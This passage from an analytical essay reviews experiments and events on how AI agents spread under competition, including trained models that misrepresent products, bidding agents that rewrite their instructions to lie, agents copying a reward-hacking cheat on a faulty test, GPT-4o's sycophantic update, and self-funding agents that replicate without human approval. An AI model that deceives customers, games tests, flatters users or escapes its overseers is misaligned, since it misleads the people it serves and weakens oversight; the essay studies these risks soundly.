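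Another model, gpt-4o, then checked messages about new products, candidates and stories for misconduct. El and Zou's headline results are:

- 6.3 percent more sales, with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing;
- 4.9 percent more votes, with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric;
- 7.5 percent more engagement on social media, with 188.6 percent more disinformation and 16.3 percent more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

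Some of these figures pair one trained model's gain with another's misconduct. The sales gain comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, while the rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama after text feedback. The election result combines Llama's votes with Qwen's misconduct. Only the social media figures all come from the same trained model. The table below matches each gain with the same model's conduct. Win rates are against the untrained version, so 50 percent would mean no improvement.

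| Setting | Model and training | Win rate | Misconduct | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | Invented numbers | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | Invented numbers | 5.70% | 6.97% |
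| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | Populist language | 26.69% | 30.01% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Invented numbers | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.86% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | Invented numbers | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches in a thousand. Even this is uncertain, because the trained and untrained models had the same rate, 2.54 percent, in two of El and Zou's three runs. The evidence that Qwen invented more numbers on social media is firmer, since the increase was about three posts in a hundred and appeared in every run. But Llama invented fewer numbers after the same training.

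The extra misrepresentation can explain only a small part of the extra sales. Even if each of those three pitches in a thousand won only because of the lie, they would add just 0.3 percentage points to the win rate, whereas Llama gained 5.9 points. Training seems mainly to have made the pitches more appealing.

The measure of misconduct is also rough. El and Zou count any number that does not appear in the source text as disinformation, so their measure includes harmless additions and misses lies without numbers. For sales, gpt-4o judged whether a pitch recommended or excused unfair or deceptive conduct, which is an odd test of whether the pitch itself was false. Its answers still matched human annotators' answers in 18 of 20 sampled cases.

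The simulated customers had no way to detect a lie because they saw two pitches but not the product description. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, although the description named no material. No customer received the case or could return it, so the claim could win a sale without reducing later sales.

El and Zou also asked 38 people to compare 49 pairs of descriptions. The participants preferred the trained Llama's version 56.2 percent of the time, almost the same rate as the simulated customers. This confirms that the pitches were more persuasive, but the participants couldn't check the claims either. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know enough to penalise fabrication.

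The results also depended on the type of audience. When El and Zou replaced the characters' biographies with details such as age, education and income, training still raised win rates and, on average, sales misrepresentation. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception*, agents changed their instructions instead of their weights. The experiment used 50 scenarios in which two agents bid for a client's contract. In one, the client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges $6,500, so neither can truthfully promise to meet both limits.

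GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only what the bidders said, and an auditor, who knew their real costs and schedules. After a session of bidding, each agent worked out why it had won or lost and rewrote its own instructions. Each agent did this only once, so the experiment measures a single step of self-revision.

Six models took part, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max. When their original instructions did not mention deception, their average win rate rose from 6 to 37 percent after the revision, and the share of turns containing a false claim rose from 48 to 63 percent. Both figures rose for every model. Even before the revision, at least 84 percent of each model's sessions included a false claim.

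It is unclear how many of the new wins came from lying. Before the revision, the first bidder won 2 to 10 percent of contracts and the second won 0 to 4 percent. The client apparently rejected both bidders in most pairs, even though it was instructed to name a winner. It was also instructed to check whether a bidder had explicitly promised to meet the requirements. An agent could therefore win more contracts by addressing each requirement more clearly, and false promises would count as much as true ones.

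The researchers also steered some of the revisions, using three models and ten scenarios. In the honesty-guided condition, they advised agents not to lie because getting caught would ruin their reputation. In the deception-guided condition, they told agents that winning mattered more than ethics. Gemini won every contract after honesty-guided revision, and Kimi K2 won 90 percent after deception-guided revision.

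The honesty-guided agents were not honest, so this result doesn't show whether a truthful bidder would have stayed competitive. The auditor found false claims in about 40 percent of their turns. With honesty guidance, Gemini and Kimi lied in fewer turns than after neutral revision, but they made more distinct false claims per session (more than five, compared with fewer than four). The agents' original instructions also allowed deception, which conflicted with the advice to be honest.

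Deceptive strategies transferred better to new tasks. The researchers took strategies that agents had developed in one scenario and tried them in nine others. Agents without a revised strategy won 11 to 22 percent of the contracts in these scenarios. Gemini and Qwen won all of them after deception-guided revision. Qwen won 67 percent after honesty-guided revision, which is still at least three times the unrevised rate. The gap between the two kinds of revision may reflect different outcomes in only three of the nine scenarios.

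*Evolving Deception* concludes that deception is a general skill, whereas honest selling has to fit the particular job. Much of this difference may arise because clients cannot check what bidders tell them. A promise to meet any deadline works on every client who cannot check it, but an honest bidder needs a real strength to offer. GPT-4o's choices agreed with those of human experts in 96 percent of sampled sessions, but the experts, like GPT-4o, judged the bids from the transcript and did not see whether the winner delivered.

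Some evidence supports Hendrycks's worry about self-deception. After deception-guided revision, Gemini and Qwen failed to acknowledge about 30 percent of their false statements when assessing their own conduct. In the other conditions, they acknowledged all their false statements. However, some agents described their lies as bluffing or ordinary bargaining, so they may have changed what they called a lie without believing the false claims.

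The researchers call deception an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, meaning that once it is common, a rare alternative cannot spread. Their experiment doesn't test this, because no agent gained copies at a rival's expense and they didn't introduce a few honest agents into a population of liars to see whether honesty would spread.

### Copying a colleague's cheat

Agents can also pick up habits from each other while their weights and instructions stay the same. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. *Reward hacking* means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

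Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could either report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated.

Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of their colleagues' code from the previous round. An automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected otherwise. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. These agents all used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. In later tests, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found Claude Opus 4.7 much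 more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy cheats, so which models copy cheats more often may depend on the task.

An accepted cheat could spread because other agents think it is allowed or because it shows them a method that works, and both appear to matter. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw them still cheated. A firm that records an agent's lie in a shared log may therefore teach other agents to lie in the same way, even if it marks the lie as unacceptable.

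Vaid tested how far cheating would spread from one agent, using 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 other planted agents always submitted honest code. Cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. When the planted honest agents warned others about the faulty test, only 12 percent were cheating after three rounds.

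Agents could also learn from the failure of honest work. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest colleagues fail, even though they had seen no one cheat. None cheated when the record was empty.

The cheating habit did not last well. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat and stayed in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents whose first record had been empty. The rate was 39 percent for fresh agents given only their predecessors' notes. A new copy would therefore inherit little of the habit unless the firm also gave it the old conversation or the record containing the cheat.

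### Tournaments in which agents gain copies

In tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, researchers can change how many copies of an agent take part without changing the agent. In the version used here, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who betray each other get 1 each. A player who betrays a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. Each player sees the other's last move before choosing again.

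Cooperation depends on how long the players expect to keep playing. Let δ be the chance of another round, and suppose the other player cooperates until betrayed, then never again. Cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − δ) on average, while betraying from the start earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation is better when δ is above one half. If the match has a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, cooperation earns 30 points and betrayal 14. If the chance is 75 percent, cooperation earns 4 and betrayal about 5.3.

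Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, let language models compete against ten classic strategies, such as tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move. Each of their main tournaments began with 24 agents, two of each type. After each of five phases, each type gained or lost copies depending on how well it scored. This is selection among fixed agents, and they strengthened it by squaring each type's score relative to the average.

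When matches had a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini cooperated in 88 percent of its moves and grew from two copies to three. When the chance was 25 percent, no type of agent gained or lost a copy. When it was 75 percent, gpt-4o-mini cooperated in 96 percent of its moves and had died out by the third phase. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85 percent of its moves in the longest matches but only 2 percent in the shortest, where it grew from two copies to 16.

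Gemini resembles the agent that tells the truth only where refunds are easy to get. Its weights and prompt were essentially the same in each tournament, but it had information about how likely the match was to end and changed its behaviour accordingly. Selection then favoured a conditional cooperator over one that cooperated regardless.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a gain of one or two copies could be luck. In a tournament mostly between language models, Claude 3 Haiku and gpt-4o-mini each cooperated in about 96 percent of moves, but Claude went from four copies to five while gpt-4o-mini fell from four to three.

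Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked models to write complete strategies in advance, which they then turned into computer programs. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote strategies with aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes. In populations of 12 players, the researchers repeatedly copied one player, chosen with probability proportional to its score, and replaced a random player with the copy. They continued this procedure, called a *Moran process*, until all players had the same attitude.

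*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Mini. The table shows how often aggressive players took over, as ranges across models and prompts. In the runs with mistakes, each move had a 10 percent chance of flipping to its opposite.

| Aggressive players at the start | Mistakes | Expected by chance | Willis and colleagues | Zúñiga Bolívar |
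|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | No | 33% | 4–19% | 2–27% |
| 4 of 12 | Yes | 33% | 15–37% | 14–40% |
| 8 of 12 | No | 67% | 35–66% | 12–65% |
| 8 of 12 | Yes | 67% | 41–63% | 52–77% |

Selection worked against aggression in every case without mistakes, though sometimes only barely. ChatGPT-4o's standard strategies show why the starting mix matters. With eight aggressive players and two of each other type, each type's expected score is about 21.4 points from a round of matches. The aggressive players took over in 66 percent of runs, about what chance alone would produce. Cooperative players have the advantage if there are more of them than this to cooperate with each other, but lose it if there are fewer.

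Mistakes help aggressive players, perhaps because a partner cannot tell a deliberate betrayal from an accident. Aggressive players also did better when models were asked to criticise and rewrite their strategies. In Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies earned 61 percent as much as its cooperative ones before this revision and 91 percent afterwards. Willis and colleagues found that their revised aggressive strategies did better partly because they cooperated more, so cooperation may not fall much when an "aggressive" type wins.

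Differences between companies' models have not been stable. In 2024, Vallinder and Hughes applied selection to models playing a donor game, in which players give up resources to benefit others and reputation affects who receives help. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most cooperative, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. By 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The games differ, so newer models may not fully explain the change.

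*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* is closer to a market, because users' choices determine how many copies of each type run. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that newer models led to worse outcomes for society in that study. He leaves open whether population size or the way strategies spread explains the difference from the 12-player results.

### From the experiments to a market

The changes in El and Zou's trained models, the self-revising bidders and Vaid's teams all belong in the transmission term of the Price equation. None of these experiments shows copies of dishonest agents replacing honest agents. The tournaments do measure selection, but they measure selection on willingness to cooperate, in a game where victims learn of a betrayal immediately.

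A retrained model could still spread by selection if a deployer ran it alongside the original. Suppose shoppers compare randomly paired pitches from the trained and untrained Llama, and the deployer reallocates copies in proportion to sales. The model trained with text feedback sells about 13 percent more per copy, so its share of copies grows from 50 to 90 percent in about 18 cycles. Misrepresentation also rises, but only from about 2.4 to 2.6 percent of pitches. A fork that kept the better writing and dropped the extra lies would sell almost as well.

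Adaptation may do more harm than selection in the short run. A single rewrite raised the bidding agents' share of deceptive turns by 15 percentage points. In the filter shop, selection would take between six and seven months to reduce the honest share from 50% to 35%.

Deception wins in the bidding contests, but cooperation often wins in the tournaments. Much of this difference may come from the chance of discovery, because deception was never discovered in the bidding contests and always discovered in the tournaments without mistakes. Most real customers would discover it some of the time. The simulated market that charged agents for each token did copy agents according to profit, but it tested them on arithmetic rather than honesty.

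Han and colleagues consider how to connect short behavioural experiments with long-term evolution an open question. One way to start would be to extend the bidding contests so that clients sometimes discover after delivery that a promise was false, and can refuse to hire any copy of that agent again. Researchers would need to include honest bidders and copy each agent according to its earnings. Repeating the experiment with different chances of discovery would show how likely discovery has to be before honest agents stop losing share.

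## Who decides which agents get copied

In the tournaments, researchers gave extra copies to the types that scored best. In a market, developers decide which models to release, deployers decide which agents to run, and users decide which to use again. Any of them could prefer an honest agent to one that earns slightly more. Hendrycks and two philosophers disagree about how much such preferences can achieve under competition.

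### AI as a domesticated animal

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems vary, inherit traits and spread at different rates, but deny that this is enough to predict selfish AIs. Dogs meet the same conditions, yet most are friendly because breeders have killed aggressive dogs or refused to breed from them. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems pass it because people decide which ones to develop and release, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

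Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He relies on a minimal definition, which also covers dog breeding, to show that AIs undergo natural selection. He then predicts selfishness from the effects of *blind* selection, in which nobody chooses. They apply Godfrey-Smith's framework, which grades evolving populations by how closely they resemble the textbook case, and find little resemblance in AI development. Engineers can make large, planned changes instead of small random ones, and firms borrow ideas from each other, so AI systems don't have separate lines of descent. Above all, people with some foresight choose what to keep.

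A domesticated AI can still be dangerous. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army that picks its deadliest AI systems is domesticating them too. The danger Boudry and Friederich take most seriously in Hendrycks's account is that AIs might "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for money and computing power. They agree that such AIs could come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. But they think intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution, in which case it still wouldn't be blind.

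Boudry and Friederich respond to the objection that an already selfish AI might hide its selfishness from its breeders. They reply that this assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. For selection to be the cause, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and breeding against it. This reply works less well for honesty. A sales agent can lie without any selfish motive, and an owner who looks only at sales will see a small improvement each month.

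### Control in name only

In an appendix to his paper, Hendrycks argues that people often have only nominal power over artificial selection, because competition determines what they choose. A manager might prefer a cautious agent but buy a reckless one because every rival has done so. Agents can also become too entangled in daily life to replace, just as it is too late to shut down the internet and design a more secure one.

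Boudry and Friederich answer with the history of two dangerous technologies, aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers want safety and regulators demand it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Critics of nuclear power once expected competition to weaken its safety standards, but it became one of the safest sources of energy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI will be harder to regulate, because it has far more uses and engineers understand it less well. They point out that plant breeders also worked for centuries without understanding genes, and that they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

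Aviation is a better guide to how markets treat some kinds of caution than to how they treat honesty. Plane crashes are widely reported, so a careless airline loses customers who weren't on the flight. But a family that drinks lead-contaminated water because a sales agent lied about a filter may never find out.

The two sides broadly agree on premise 1, that agents differ, and on premise 2, that copies inherit the differences, although borrowing between firms weakens inheritance within a lineage. They disagree mainly about premise 3, that the agents we would want spread more slowly, and premise 4, that nothing offsets this. Hendrycks's point about nominal control doesn't settle premise 3, because if competition forces owners to run whatever earns most, they will run liars only where lying earns most.

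But the domestication reply doesn't show that honesty would survive, either. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025), a shorter version of the argument, says that even hostile nations would not want AIs that ignore their makers' aims. That is a good reason to expect selection for obedience, but an obedient agent can still lie to everyone except its owner. The filter shop's agents are fully domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's definition, because the owner decides every month how many copies of each to run, yet the number of copies of the honest agent still dwindles.

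### OpenAI's flattering update

Breeders like the floppy ears of cocker spaniels, and the ears do them little harm. Boudry and Friederich joke that the spaniels' genes could be said to manipulate breeders by making the ears irresistible, though they think this description explains nothing. Other traits that please the person choosing do that person more harm, and *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily, may be one of them.

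On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version agreed with users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains a model by scoring its responses on several measures and making high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, it had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, weakened the main score that had been limiting flattery.

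The company then tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated tests also looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that an OpenAI update had made GPT-4o too flattering. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. GPT-4o was serving hundreds of millions of people at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. One firm had therefore changed the assistant for a vast number of users and reversed the change within days.

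Most of this was adaptation, since OpenAI retrained an existing model and then replaced the old version everywhere. Selection occurred when the company compared the two versions and chose between them based on users' reactions. The correction was much faster than in the filter shop, where staff restored the honesty line in a few percent of copies each month. OpenAI could restore almost every copy at once because it ran them itself and had kept the earlier version.

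Such control helps only if the firm notices the problem and wants to fix it. This update made the model flatter users enough to cause a public backlash. The same change spread evenly over ten updates might have passed every test. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when users react favourably. It also said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. These changes make the decision depend less on users' first impressions and more on the developer's judgement.

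### What users choose

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from several developers and found that flattery was common beyond one faulty update. The models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. One test used posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 percent of the cases in which the forum had judged that the writer was in the wrong.

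In one of the experiments in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel they had had with someone, using one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to treat the person's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified. After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the approving version rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right than the others did, and were about 10 percent less willing to make amends. They also rated the quality of its answers 9 percent higher and their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher. The two groups were about equally likely to call their version objective or fair, so many people who talked to the approving one may not have realised that it was flattering them.

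The experiment is weaker evidence about honesty than it may seem, because neither version was honest. The researchers had told the second one to disapprove of whatever the person had done, whereas a truthful adviser would sometimes have taken the person's side. Some people may simply have disliked undeserved criticism.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a fairer comparison, in which 500 people had short conversations with a flattering assistant, a neutral one and a challenging one, then chose which they would most like to continue with. The flattering assistant was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected from an even split. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than those who chose another assistant to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

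Nearly half the participants chose one of the other two assistants. If everyone keeps using their own favourite, the flattering assistant settles at about 55 percent of the market and the others survive, but if a developer holds a vote and gives everyone the winner, the flattering assistant gets 100 percent. OpenAI's test before the GPT-4o update was closer to a vote. The company has also promised to give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves, which would let people choose a franker or more flattering assistant.

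Neither experiment shows that people would leave the assistant they already use for one that flatters them more. The participants paid nothing, had no saved conversations to lose, and didn't have to weigh flattery against price or ability. A 13 percent higher rating for "likely to use again" doesn't mean that 13 percent more people would come back. A developer could measure the effect by giving randomly chosen customers a less flattering version for six months and counting how many cancelled.

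Users may select for flattery in personal advice and against it in programming, even when the same model does both jobs. Someone who wants comfort after a quarrel gets it immediately and may never learn that the advice was bad, whereas a firm whose coding agent praises faulty software will probably discover the faults when the software fails.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Caution can also put a developer at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy listed dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, and tied each level of capability to stricter safeguards. Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take whatever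 its rivals do from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as a reason not to pause alone. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a company executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

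In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons less directly related to competition. It said it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it lacked good evidence that the risk was high. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND says that meeting its standard for security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

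Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gives most weight to flaws in the old design. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that protecting models from state-backed hackers in the time available would have required a pause, or something close to one, perhaps for years. He thinks pausing alone would probably look like a false alarm, though he can imagine cases where it would be the best option. He also worries that rigid promises lead staff to meet the letter of a rule and neglect more useful work.

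How much Anthropic gave up depends on how firm the old commitment was. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that it was always conditional, because a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a threshold without equivalent ones. But Anthropic used to promise strong future safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if others lagged behind. It now promises weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because the company kept its existing safeguards and will publish regular reports on risk. They still fear that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

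A harsher critic, the blogger thezvi, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks it was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held to account for having made the promise. Thezvi also quotes Ruben Bloom, who says he predicted years ago that competitive pressure would erode such commitments. Thezvi expects the company to be able to justify almost any release by pointing to a less careful rival.

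This is some evidence for Hendrycks's claim about nominal control, since a firm that wanted to be cautious decided it couldn't commit to caution. But the market didn't force the decision at the time. Anthropic changed its policy because of what it expected competitors to do, much as Bostrom feared that states would give up their better policies before being defeated. Selection among firms played no direct part, because no cautious developer had failed or been replaced by a reckless one.

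Anthropic also kept some caution that costs it business. It still runs filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, although Karnofsky says they sometimes stop legitimate requests and annoy customers. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since February, and version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026. These revisions concern what the company will build and release, and are little evidence of whether its models are honest with customers.

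### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update because it controlled the running copies. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control. Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen have released models that anyone can download, and seven of the 11 models Cheng and colleagues tested were of this kind. If a developer later finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

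Anyone with the weights can also train a fork, and people have shared forks that no longer refuse dangerous or offensive requests. Some users want fewer refusals. Boudry notes that some models have become so careful about sensitive topics that users complain they are boring. A model that declines a harmless medical question loses the user to one that answers it, so deployers may want a more permissive fork even if they have no interest in weapons.

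Removing refusals makes a model less cautious, but not necessarily less honest. A fork without refusals may answer every dangerous question truthfully, and a model that refuses all such questions may still flatter its users. Competition could therefore remove one costly value, caution, without removing another, honesty.

Download counts do not show how many copies of such forks are running. But for the most serious risks, the forks' market share hardly matters. If 99.9 percent of agents refuse to help make a weapon, someone who wants help needs to find only one that doesn't. Refusals can therefore fail to prevent harm even when cautious agents are copied far more than others.

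### Agents that pay their own way

Most forks still run on computing that a person or firm pays for. Agents that paid for their own computing would be closer to what Boudry and Friederich call feral. In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen was promoting Automaton, open-source software for running such agents. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), the software gives an agent a cryptocurrency wallet, which it can use to rent computers, buy web addresses and pay for its own use of a language model without needing human approval for each payment. The agent can also edit its own code.

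Sigil warns in his description of the project that an agent that cannot pay "stops existing". In an announcement that Bankless quotes, he says he has built the first AI that earns its existence, improves itself and "replicates without a human". COAI Research's *Position* calls the claim provocative and treats the project as a possible step towards humans gradually losing power.

Writing software that can start a copy of itself is not hard, but earning the money for the copy is, and an announcement doesn't show that any agent has done it. Tiphis's *Surviving as an AI Agent* is closer to a field report. The post, written in the name of an agent called Fortune Cat, describes more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud, the project's hosting service, and says that the agent pays its own computing bills. This claim is about staying in operation, not reproduction, and a post in an agent's name is weak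 evidence even for that. Payment records would be more convincing if they showed an agent earning a surplus from customers and spending it on a copy that then supported itself. Gifts from people who enjoy the experiment would not count as earnings.

People also keep some control over these agents. Wen says he bought more servers for Conway Cloud, so the agents depend on machines that he provides. The agents also check the code-sharing site GitHub for updates, so whoever maintains the code can change many of them at once.

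*What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* describes how selection would work among agents with real independence. In its hypothetical example, one agent keeps a log of its mistakes, solves problems with half as much text, saves money and starts a copy that inherits its lessons. A descendant wins more jobs by bidding below the usual price, and its own copies inherit the low bids. Another takes on jobs that are too hard for it, runs out of money and dies.

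The winners in this story are efficient, and they don't lie. But if agents were independent, any cost of honesty or caution would matter more, because their growth would depend on profit rather than sales. Suppose an honest agent earns $12 a day, spends $10 a day on computing and needs $100 to start a copy. It can afford one every 50 days. If lying raised its income by 10 percent, it could afford one about every 31 days. If it stayed honest and spent 10 percent more on computing to check its work, it would need 100 days. An agent that earned $10 a day could not pay for any checking, and it would have no owner to cover the loss.

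## Rules that make honesty and caution pay

An owner who values honesty can pay for it out of profit while the profit lasts. A rule can help owners who care only about money by ensuring that dishonest agents gain copies no faster than honest ones. It can do this without making any agent more honest.

### How large the penalty must be

Suppose again that dishonest agents multiply by a factor 5 percent larger than honest ones in each copying cycle. A regulator catches a dishonest lineage with probability d per cycle, and the lineage then loses a fraction f of its copies. Averaged over many lineages, the ratio of dishonest to honest copies changes each cycle by a factor of

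1.05 × (1 − df).

The advantage disappears when df is 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048. If the regulator removes the whole lineage, a detection chance of 4.8 percent per cycle is enough. If the lineage loses only a fifth of its copies, the chance has to be about 24 percent. If it loses only 4 percent, even certain detection leaves it slightly ahead.

An order to remove all of a deployer's copies might in effect remove only a fifth of them, because the deployer could obey the order and then relaunch the other four fifths under new names. The same trick weakens reputation.

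The length of the cycle matters as much as the penalty. A 4.8 percent chance of being caught each week adds up to about 92 percent over a year. A regulator that catches one dishonest lineage in twenty each year would therefore cancel an advantage of 5 percent a year, but would barely slow agents that gain 5 percent a week. If the regulator also wrongly removes 1 percent of honest lineages per cycle, it has to catch 5.7 percent of dishonest ones instead of 4.8 percent.

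Even an adequate penalty can look weak to an owner. If the regulator has a 4.8 percent chance of removing a dishonest lineage each cycle, the lineage lasts 21 cycles on average. With monthly cycles, its owner typically sees good sales for nearly two years.

### Making deployers liable

Liability makes a deployer pay for harm its agents cause. Suppose the filter shop earns 10 on each extra sale its dishonest agent makes, and one deceived buyer in twenty sues and wins. Damages have to reach 200 per successful suit before lying stops being profitable. Hendrycks expects some firms to let their agents break the law whenever the fines do not exceed the profits, and damages of 100 would still leave such a firm an average profit of 5 per extra sale.

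California's AB316, which became law on 13 October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025), prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It therefore applies to a deployer who forks an agent as well as to the original developer.

The law firm Baker Botts points out that defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault, and it suggests that deployers check how their contracts with AI suppliers divide the risk. That division could affect which agents spread. A contract that passes the whole cost to the developer gives the developer a stronger reason to train honest agents, but gives the deployer less reason to choose them.

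Another law firm's article, Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, says that responsibility for agents' actions is unsettled and that product liability and negligence are becoming central. A plaintiff might argue that an agent was defective because it did not require human approval for high-stakes actions. If courts accept such arguments, a cautious agent could save its owner money by taking the time to ask for approval.

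### Identifying agents and their owners

A court or regulator can penalise a lineage only if it can find the copies and the people who run them. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose *identity binding* in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. This means verifying a person's or company's identity and linking it to an agent or its actions, much as a licence plate links a car to a driver. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity confidential until someone needed it for legal action.

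They also propose an *agent ID* for each running instance. It could carry certificates and link any sub-agents to the agent that created them. Existing login tokens cannot do this, because each works with only one service. The IDs would reduce privacy somewhat, and thieves could steal them or use them to pick out valuable targets.

A register that worked against selection would also have to record which agents are forks of which. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a prototype that treats an agent's program code as its identity and ties the code to an operator. But a fork with one altered line would count as a new agent, and a penalty on its parent would miss it unless the register linked the two. Regulators could not easily recognise the fork by its conduct either, because an agent can act differently each time it receives the same prompt, as *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the technology,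 notes. The survey also describes credentials that bind an agent to its owner, although most standards work treats agents as running software rather than as users.

Estonia has come close to creating a public register. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet approved a bill on 12 November 2026 that would let people register a code for software acting on their behalf. The government had already narrowed the plan so that at first only individuals could register, with one agent each, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). A register without companies would not cover the filter shop. The article also reports that experts expected security risks and doubted the plan would meet its goals.

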